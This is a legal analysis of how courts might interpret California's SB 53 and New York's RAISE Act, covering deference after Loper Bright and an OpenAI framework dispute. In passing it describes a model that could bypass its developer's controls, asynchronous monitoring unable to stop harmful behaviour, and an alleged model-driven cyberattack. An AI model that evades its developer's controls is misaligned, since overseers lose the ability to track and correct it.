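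The size of the penalties also gives developers an argument about fair notice. The agents and brokers in the insurance case challenged the regulation before DFS had enforced it against anyone, so they had to show that it was vague in every application. A developer that James sued for $1 million would have an easier task, because it could argue only that the regulation, as it stood when the company published its framework, did not give fair notice that this framework was deficient. That argument would be strong if DFS first explained "specifically enough" after the company had published, but weak if the company had ignored a bulletin explaining the phrase for a year.

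## What Loper Bright changes in state and federal courts

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told federal courts to stop accepting agencies' readings of federal statutes just because the wording is ambiguous. New York's highest court deferred to DFS in 2025. The two rulings don't conflict, because *Loper Bright* interpreted an act of Congress that does not cover state agencies. The decision can still influence state judges, and an AI developer that sues in federal court may try to use it.

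### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

*Chevron* (1984) was about the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Companies in areas with poor air quality needed a permit to build or modify a major source of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states count a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. An environmental group objected to this reading.

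The Supreme Court upheld the agency's reading and set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question, and if so applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

*Loper Bright* began with a fee for fishing boats, as Casey recounts in *The End of Chevron* (2024). A federal statute lets the National Marine Fisheries Service put observers on boats and makes the owners pay for them in certain circumstances. It doesn't say whether owners of Atlantic herring boats can be made to pay. The Service made them pay up to $710 a day, and two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*.

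In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section requires deferential review of an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but sets no deferential standard for legal questions. Roberts concluded that judges must exercise independent judgment and find the statute's best reading. He also rejected the presumption behind *Chevron* that Congress leaves ambiguities for agencies to resolve, because many ambiguities are probably unintentional.

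Judges can still use an agency's reading to help them interpret a statute. Roberts kept *Skidmore*, the 1944 decision that Brown drew on in *Yamaha*, and wrote that a reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has held it consistently.

Chief Justice Roberts also recognized that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion. A federal labor law, for example, exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" and tells the Secretary of Labor to define that term by regulation. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate within the limits of a flexible term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In these cases, the reviewing court decides for itself how far the delegation extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

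Flexible words such as "reasonable" could cause the most trouble, because a court that always read them as delegating authority to an agency would bring back much of *Chevron*. Judges have to ask who gets to make the choice under the statute. When SB 53 allows "another reasonable schedule", developers choose the schedule, not OES.

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress would usually prefer expert agencies, which answer to an elected president, to fill the gaps in its statutes. She pointed out that the court had upheld agency readings under *Chevron* in more than 70 decisions. Roberts answered that the results of those decisions would stand.

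### Why the ruling does not bind state courts

The federal APA applies only to federal agencies, and OES and DFS are state agencies. Roberts also discussed Article III of the US Constitution, but that article creates the federal courts and does not divide power within a state government.

State courts also have final authority over what state law means, a rule the US Supreme Court has followed since *Murdock v. City of Memphis* (1875). If the California Supreme Court interprets "approaches" in SB 53, the US Supreme Court cannot overrule that interpretation. It can decide only whether the law, read that way, violates federal law.

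State review statutes are often worded differently too. Casey, who heads the constitutional and administrative law division of the Massachusetts Attorney General's office, notes that his state's statute has no equivalent of "decide all relevant questions of law" and requires judges to give "due weight" to an agency's experience, technical competence and specialized knowledge. Under New York's Article 78, judges consider whether an agency's decision "was affected by an error of law", but the statute doesn't specify how much they should defer to the agency in deciding that. Roberts's argument from the wording of section 706 therefore doesn't apply easily to Massachusetts or New York.

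### How the states have responded

The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that campaigns against deference and helped develop model legislation to abolish it, publishes a survey of all 50 states, with the latest entry dated June 2026. The totals below come from counting the survey's entries.

| The survey's description | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reformed: the state has ended or limited deference | 22 | Florida, Ohio, Texas |
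| Inconsistent: courts defer to some readings or in some cases | 22 | California, New York, Virginia |
| Full deference | 6 | Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey |

Thirteen of the 22 reforming states acted before *Loper Bright* was decided in June 2024, beginning with Delaware in 1999. The other nine have acted since, most by statute. They include Alabama, where the state supreme court had already limited deference in 2016 and the legislature abolished it in March 2026.

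The reforms also differ in strength. Texas judges may still consider an agency's reading if it is reasonable and fits the statute's wording. In Missouri and Oklahoma, a judge who is still unsure what a statute means in a case brought by or against an agency must choose a reasonable reading that limits the agency's power. A statute like that would greatly help an AI developer facing a penalty, but neither California nor New York has one.

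The survey's label "inconsistent" is unfair to California, whose courts apply the single *Yamaha* test. The survey counts Delaware as reformed, even though its rule is similar. Delaware judges may give an agency's reading due weight but may not accept it merely because it is rational. The survey's entries for California and New York also cite no decision later than 2019, so they omit *Wang* and the 2025 rooftop-solar ruling, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Dials Back Deference* describes as bringing California closer to *Loper Bright*. The label suits New York better, because its judges often disagree about which category a case belongs in.

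*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. According to the survey, Illinois courts may defer to an agency's reading even when a statute is unambiguous, so the same statutory wording could give officials more influence in Illinois than in California.

### The argument from separation of powers

Opponents of deference have a constitutional argument that does not depend on the federal APA. They argue that a state constitution gives the judicial power to judges, and that a judge who accepts an agency's reading she thinks is wrong gives part of that power to the executive. The Arkansas Supreme Court ended deference for this reason in 2020. The Ohio Supreme Court extended the argument in 2023 to agencies' readings of their own regulations, reasoning that an agency that writes, interprets and enforces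 a rule holds all three kinds of government power. The Mississippi Supreme Court went furthest, holding in 2020 that the legislature could not order judges to defer.

Casey replies that each state can read its own constitution differently. Massachusetts courts deferred to agencies long before *Chevron* and continued after *Loper Bright*. He adds that Massachusetts voters elect five executive officers, all of whom oversee agencies, which gives the public more control over state agency decisions than over federal ones. New Yorkers also elect their attorney general, but the governor appoints the head of DFS, so Casey's point about elections supports James's readings better than the department's.

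His reply shows that state courts are free to keep deferring to agencies, but it gives weaker support for the view that they should. A long tradition can be mistaken, and public control over an agency doesn't make its officials better at reading statutes.

In California the argument would change little, because Brown adopted most of it in 1998, along with an exception for delegated power.

*Loper Bright* could change more in New York. In the apprentice case, the Court of Appeals treated the meaning of "work as such" as a technical question, so it asked only whether the labor department's reading was rational. *Loper Bright* would have required it to choose the better reading. In New York's defence, the judge decides independently whether a question needs the agency's knowledge. But deferring to the agency on those questions resembles *Chevron*, because it assumes that the legislature wanted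 the agency to answer them, and Roberts considered that assumption a fiction. One member of the Court of Appeals had already written in a 2019 tax case that delegating interpretation to an agency would be "an error of constitutional dimension".

Even if New York adopted *Loper Bright* in full, DFS could still bind the courts by regulation, because its rulemaking power under the RAISE Act is close to the power to fill in details that Chief Justice Roberts described. An FAQ answer on what "extensively" means would lose more weight, since a judge could no longer accept it just because it was rational.

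### Which court will hear the dispute

A penalty suit by either attorney general would ordinarily stay in state court. The claim arises under state law, and federal courts could not hear it as a dispute between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. The developer cannot move the case to federal court just by raising a federal defence, such as that federal law overrides the statute. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, though it rests on other laws, began in San Francisco Superior Court.

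A developer that wants a federal judge has to sue first and allege a violation of federal law. It might argue that the act forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, is unconstitutionally vague, or is preempted (overridden) by a federal law. It cannot sue in federal court on the ground that state officials are misreading SB 53, because the US Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that federal courts may not order state officials to obey state law. No developer appears to have brought a federal challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

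*Loper Bright* could help the states in a preemption case. A federal agency's rule can override state AI laws only if Congress has given the agency that power. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have asked the court to defer to its reading of an ambiguous statute. Now it has to persuade the court that its reading is the best one.

The ruling might also affect SB 53 through the federal incident-reporting standards that OES may designate. A federal regulation with doubtful statutory support is now easier to overturn. If a court struck one down after OES had designated it, developers might have to return to California's own reporting rules.

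### How a federal judge reads a state statute

A federal court interpreting SB 53 must follow the California Supreme Court, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). If the state's highest court has not decided the point, the federal judge predicts what it would decide, usually based on lower state courts' rulings. The prediction doesn't bind state courts, and a later decision by the state's highest court replaces it.

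A federal appeals court can also certify the question, which means asking the state's highest court to answer it. The highest courts in California and New York can accept a certified question when the answer could decide the case and no controlling precedent exists, but they don't have to. GEICO's dispute with the acupuncturist reached New York's highest court this way. Neither state takes certified questions from federal trial judges, so a developer could spend a year or more litigating before a federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court what "approaches" means.

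*Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988) shows why a federal court might ask a state's highest court what a state law means instead of relying on the attorney general's reading. Virginia had made it a crime to display sexually explicit material where children could look through it, and booksellers presented 16 books they feared the law covered. The state's attorney general said it covered none of them. The US Supreme Court would not treat that reading as authoritative, because it did not bind Virginia's courts. The Court certified the question to the Virginia Supreme Court, which answered that the law did not cover the books.

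The attorney general's view still matters. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court wrote that a federal court considering a challenge to a whole law must consider any narrowing interpretation that a state court or enforcement agency has offered. The two decisions are consistent if the judge must consider the official's reading but need not accept it.

A promise by Bonta to read SB 53 narrowly might carry somewhat more weight than the Virginia attorney general's promise did, because only Bonta can sue for SB 53's penalties. Local prosecutors in Virginia could have ignored their attorney general's promise. But Bonta's successor could abandon his promise, and a state judge could reject the narrow reading.

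It is less settled whether a federal judge must also apply the state's rules on deference, and the US Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the question. *Erie* suggests that the judge should. The California Supreme Court would weigh an agency's reading under *Yamaha*, and New York's Court of Appeals would first ask whether the question was technical. A federal judge who skipped those steps would predict the state courts' decisions less accurately, and a developer could get a different reading of the same statute by choosing federal court over state court.

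A developer could reply that *Loper Bright* describes independent judgment as part of a federal judge's job, whether the statute is state or federal. That argument seems weaker, because Section 706 does not cover state agencies, and a judge who concludes that New York law makes a rational DFS reading decisive has used her own judgment about New York law. The dispute would rarely matter in a California case, because *Yamaha* and *Loper Bright* both leave the decision to the judge, but it could determine the outcome of a New York case about a technical term.

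A valid quasi-legislative regulation is easier to deal with because it is part of state law, and a federal court would apply it much as it would a statute.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

A federal case about another California AI law, AB 2013, shows how much a judge can leave undecided. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering 12 listed topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. The AI company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a summary by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

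Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. On free speech, he thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because it gives customers information for choosing among AI models. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win under that test.

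xAI also argued that the law was too vague. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" might be unclear standing alone, but thought the list of topics made up for it. The statute doesn't define "dataset", yet xAI had used the word easily throughout its own complaint. When the company asked whether the law covers systems licensed from others, Bernal answered that it had not alleged that it had any. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

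Bernal left open whether AB 2013 covers data used for testing. The law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development", which could include testing data. He wanted evidence of what legislators intended and how the industry uses the words. In the passages on vagueness that the Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he did not rely on any agency's interpretation. A carefully reasoned agency reading would have been relevant, because a California court would consider it.

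The order suggests that SB 53's list of ten subjects would help the state defend "approaches" against a vagueness claim. But a word can be clear enough to satisfy the Constitution and still have two plausible readings. Bernal could postpone choosing between them because xAI had to show that it would probably win, whereas a state judge deciding whether a framework violated SB 53 would have to choose.

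xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It urged the court on November 18, 2026, to reverse, and the court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

On November 9, the Ninth Circuit ruled on similar duties for climate disclosures. It let California keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). But it held that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring companies to report indirect emissions from sources they do not control and to publish reports on climate-related financial risks. An AI developer would compare its framework to those risk reports. The state would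 answer that a framework is more like a report of the company's own emissions because it describes the company's own procedures.

An attorney general may therefore want to read SB 53 narrowly in federal court, where that makes the law easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, and broadly in state court, where that makes it easier to win a penalty. If Bonta told a federal judge that a general description satisfies "approaches", and later told a state judge that every framework must name trigger events, the developer would quote the first statement. Under *Yamaha*, the state court would then give his reading much less weight because it was inconsistent.

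## One disputed framework clause followed through both states

No court appears to have interpreted a frontier AI framework yet, but about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its own. The dispute depends on how to read one row of a table that OpenAI wrote.

### The table and the release

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's test thresholds.

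OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a table of what follows from such a rating. For each level, one column describes the capability, another the harm it could cause, and another the safeguards OpenAI requires. The row for High cybersecurity capability describes two harms:

- The model could help people carry out many more cyberattacks.
- "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls could leave the company unable to track other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

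The safeguards column then requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". That entry does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, the company called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions.

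Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis, so Calvin is hardly neutral, but readers can check his interpretation against the table.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No California agency appears to have published a reading of the clause. In its November complaint about the Hugging Face attack, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so a judge may have to interpret the company's safety documents in that case, even though Bonta sued under other laws.

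### The case for each reading

The Midas Project can point out that the requirement already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and that OpenAI could have written another into the same entry. The framework also deals with autonomy separately, in a second table under which OpenAI will require a report on its misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that rule. Tobriner used a similar argument against IBM in the lease case. The argument is weaker here, because a company can promise both safeguards and a report on them.

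OpenAI's best argument comes from the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a harm in the column beside it. On this reading, misuse safeguards address the danger from human attackers, and misalignment safeguards address the danger from the model itself, which the table describes only together with autonomy. The row for High biological capability fits this pattern, since it describes no danger from the model and requires no misalignment safeguards.

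The Midas Project's reading seems somewhat better, because someone who wants to know what a High rating requires will look in the safeguards column, and the condition isn't there. But OpenAI's reading makes sense of the table as a whole, and a judge could reasonably adopt it.

The choice matters because OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop harmful behaviour as it happened. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, the state could use that passage to help prove the violation, but it would still have to show that the internal deployment was "large-scale".

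If OpenAI is right about the wording, the parties would have to argue about the model's autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark, and on its experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

### Which document binds OpenAI?

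On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators. The document states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. It adds that the company will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

For releases after May, OpenAI can therefore argue that breaking the *Preparedness Framework* does not break SB 53. The argument is less useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. If the *Preparedness Framework* was not OpenAI's statutory framework in February, the company would have to identify another published document that was, or admit that it violated SB 53 by not publishing one.

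The newer document, which sorts risks into three tiers, has already caused a separate dispute. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its reports on three releases, including GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had evaluated the models under the *Preparedness Framework*, but the Midas Project said that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

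OpenAI could reply that it promised in the newer framework to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". That phrase may excuse OpenAI from assigning a tier, but not from a statutory duty. When a large developer deploys a new model, both laws separately require it to publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results.

### The statute's words and the company's words

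In a penalty case over the table, the judge would have to interpret two texts, the first of which is the statute. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer is liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York's act has the same words. The judge would have to decide what compliance means, including whether a small departure counts as a failure to comply and whether a sincere misreading is a defence.

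The wording suggests that acting in good faith is no defence to breaking a framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 53 both have a good-faith exception, but only for statements. OpenAI could therefore escape a penalty for announcing that it had complied and still owe one for failing to comply. Both laws tie the amount to the violation's severity, so a reasonable mistake could reduce the penalty.

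Both laws require a developer to publish its framework so that outsiders can check the company's conduct against it. Outsiders can't check conduct against an unwritten meaning, which weakens an argument the developer might make, that "its own" framework means the framework as the company understood it.

The other text is OpenAI's table, which the deference doctrines do not cover. *Yamaha* and *Kurcsics* govern how judges treat an agency's reading of a statute, and the related principles about regulations depend on the agency having written them. No legislature enacted OpenAI's table, and neither OES nor DFS wrote it, so an official's reading of the table has no more claim to deference than any other careful reader's.

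OpenAI wrote the table, but that does not entitle it to decide afterwards what it promised. Its note in the system card resembles a litigating position, since the company published the note when the conduct was already in question and had an obvious interest in how the table was read.

Contract law is a rough guide. Courts ask what a contract's words would reasonably convey, and if doubt remains, California courts, under the Civil Code, read the contract against the party that caused the uncertainty. A framework is not a contract, because nobody bargained with OpenAI over its terms, but the reason for the rule still applies, since OpenAI could have removed the doubt with a few words. A developer would answer that courts often resolve real doubt in favour of the party facing a penalty. A judge would have to choose between these principles, and neither legislature has said which should prevail.

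An agency that wants its reading of a framework to count needs another basis, such as technical expertise. In July, outsiders argued that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had reached the *Preparedness Framework*'s "Critical" level, as Fortune (2026) reported. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Officials who have studied many incidents could help a judge decide whether an attack was novel, whether a target was well defended, or whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. In an attorney general's penalty suit, though, their views would be evidence for the judge to weigh, and OpenAI could call its own experts. Expertise helps much less in deciding whether words in one column limit a requirement in another.

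The agency could also adopt a regulation on how developers must write frameworks or how others must read them. That would turn part of the dispute over the table into a question of law, where the agency's powers matter a lot.

### Four ways to present the state's reading

In this hypothetical comparison, a developer releases a model in 2027, when both laws are in force, under a statutory framework containing the same table row. The state maintains that a safeguard applies to every model with the listed rating unless the safeguard entry itself contains a condition.

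| Where the state's reading appears | Test and likely weight in California | Test and likely weight in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the attorney general's court papers | Independent judgment under *Yamaha*; little weight on "comply" and no deference on the table | The judge reads "comply" and the table without deferring |
| In an agency's posted guidance | Probably void as an underground regulation; the reasoning may still persuade | Lawful guidance; no deference unless the question is technical |
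| In a regulation | Independent review of authority; probably invalid under current law | Review of authority under *Boreali*, then of rationality; binding if valid |
| In an agency's reading of its own regulation | If the regulation is valid, extra weight but no final say | Accepted if rational |

When the attorney general argues a reading only in court, the office's weakest point is timing, because it chose the reading after seeing what the developer had done. But the office may not need deference. If the judge thinks the safeguards column clearly supports the state's reading, the state wins that point without deference.

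If the judge finds the table unclear, the most useful evidence would probably be the developer's own records. Early drafts might show whether the developer meant autonomy to be a condition, and earlier safety reviews might show whether staff had treated it as one. Such records can be hard to obtain. In its November complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

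In California, OES's weakest point would be the form of its guidance, because a web page on how to read every framework would probably be an underground regulation. A letter to the developer before the release would serve OES better, and would also show that the developer knew of the stricter reading.

In New York, DFS would argue that the question is technical, because the answer depends on how AI companies match safeguards to risks. The developer would respond that reading a table takes no technical expertise. The developer seems to have the better argument, and if the judge agrees, DFS is owed no deference under *Gruber*. DFS's guidance is therefore most vulnerable when the judge decides whether the question is technical.

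**A regulation.** California's weakest point is authority, unless the legislature grants an agency power over frameworks in 2027.

In New York, DFS could use its rulemaking power to require developers to put every condition next to the safeguard it limits. Attorney General James could then seek a penalty for a framework with a condition in the wrong column, without proving which reading of the table was right.

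DFS could instead declare that any safeguard without a condition beside it applies unconditionally. This rule is easier to attack because the act lets companies choose their safeguards, and a developer would object that DFS had turned a limited promise into an unlimited one. DFS could answer much of that objection by giving companies time to revise their frameworks before the rule took effect, since a developer could then keep its condition by moving it next to the safeguard.

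Suppose the DFS regulation requires conditions to be "clearly stated", and DFS later issues a bulletin saying that a condition is not clearly stated if it appears only in a description of risk. A New York court would probably accept DFS's reading of its own regulation as rational. The bulletin's weakest point would be its date, if DFS issued it only after the developer released the model.

In California, an agency with power over frameworks would be safer putting the rule about the risk column in the regulation, because a court would still decide for itself what the regulation means and a general bulletin might be void.

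### Penalties for a reading announced later

A developer that loses the argument over what the disputed clause means can still object to the penalty, because constitutional due process requires the government to give fair notice of what the law demands before it punishes someone for violating it.

*General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., shows how this differs from deference. General Electric used a solvent to rinse toxic chemicals called PCBs out of old electrical transformers, then distilled the dirty solvent to reuse most of it. The Environmental Protection Agency read its regulations to require immediate incineration of the solvent, and fined the company $25,000. The court accepted the agency's reading as permissible but threw out the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified that requirement from the regulations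 and the agency's public statements.

The US Supreme Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). Federal regulators had adopted a stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity in 2004, then applied it to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast earlier. The Court set aside the regulators' orders, including fines of about $1.24 million against ABC and its affiliates.

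OpenAI could say that no official had explained how to read a framework and that it disclosed its own reading when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The state has a strong answer, because OpenAI wrote the table and could have revised it before releasing the model. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that the wording "could give the impression" that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy, so it had some warning that its promise might mean more than it intended. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release.

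OpenAI might also rely on the rule that gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to a framework, but it would have trouble calling its note a change. It could say that it changed the table on the day it published the system card and had a month to post the new version. However, it described the note as an explanation of what the table had always meant, and it left the new wording to future versions.

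The strength of a fair-notice defence therefore depends on where the stricter reading came from. If a judge finds it in the ordinary meaning of the developer's own words, the defence is weak, even if no agency had commented. In *Alvarado*, the California Supreme Court applied its method of calculating overtime to past pay even though the only state guidance was void. That case was about money a worker said he was owed, so a developer facing a penalty payable to the state would have a somewhat stronger case for leniency. The developer could also argue that an agency should not be able to give notice through a rule it had no right to issue.

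The defence is strongest if an agency issues the stricter reading after the release and the developer could not have found that reading in the framework or an earlier regulation. Courts may also defer less to a reading announced late. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the US Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's reading of its own regulations. The department had first announced the reading in court briefs, and deferring would have exposed drug companies to large claims for years of past conduct.

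The court could refuse the penalty for lack of fair notice and still accept the state's interpretation, as in *General Electric*. The developer would then have notice of that interpretation before its next release, and its successful defence would not entitle it to keep its own reading.
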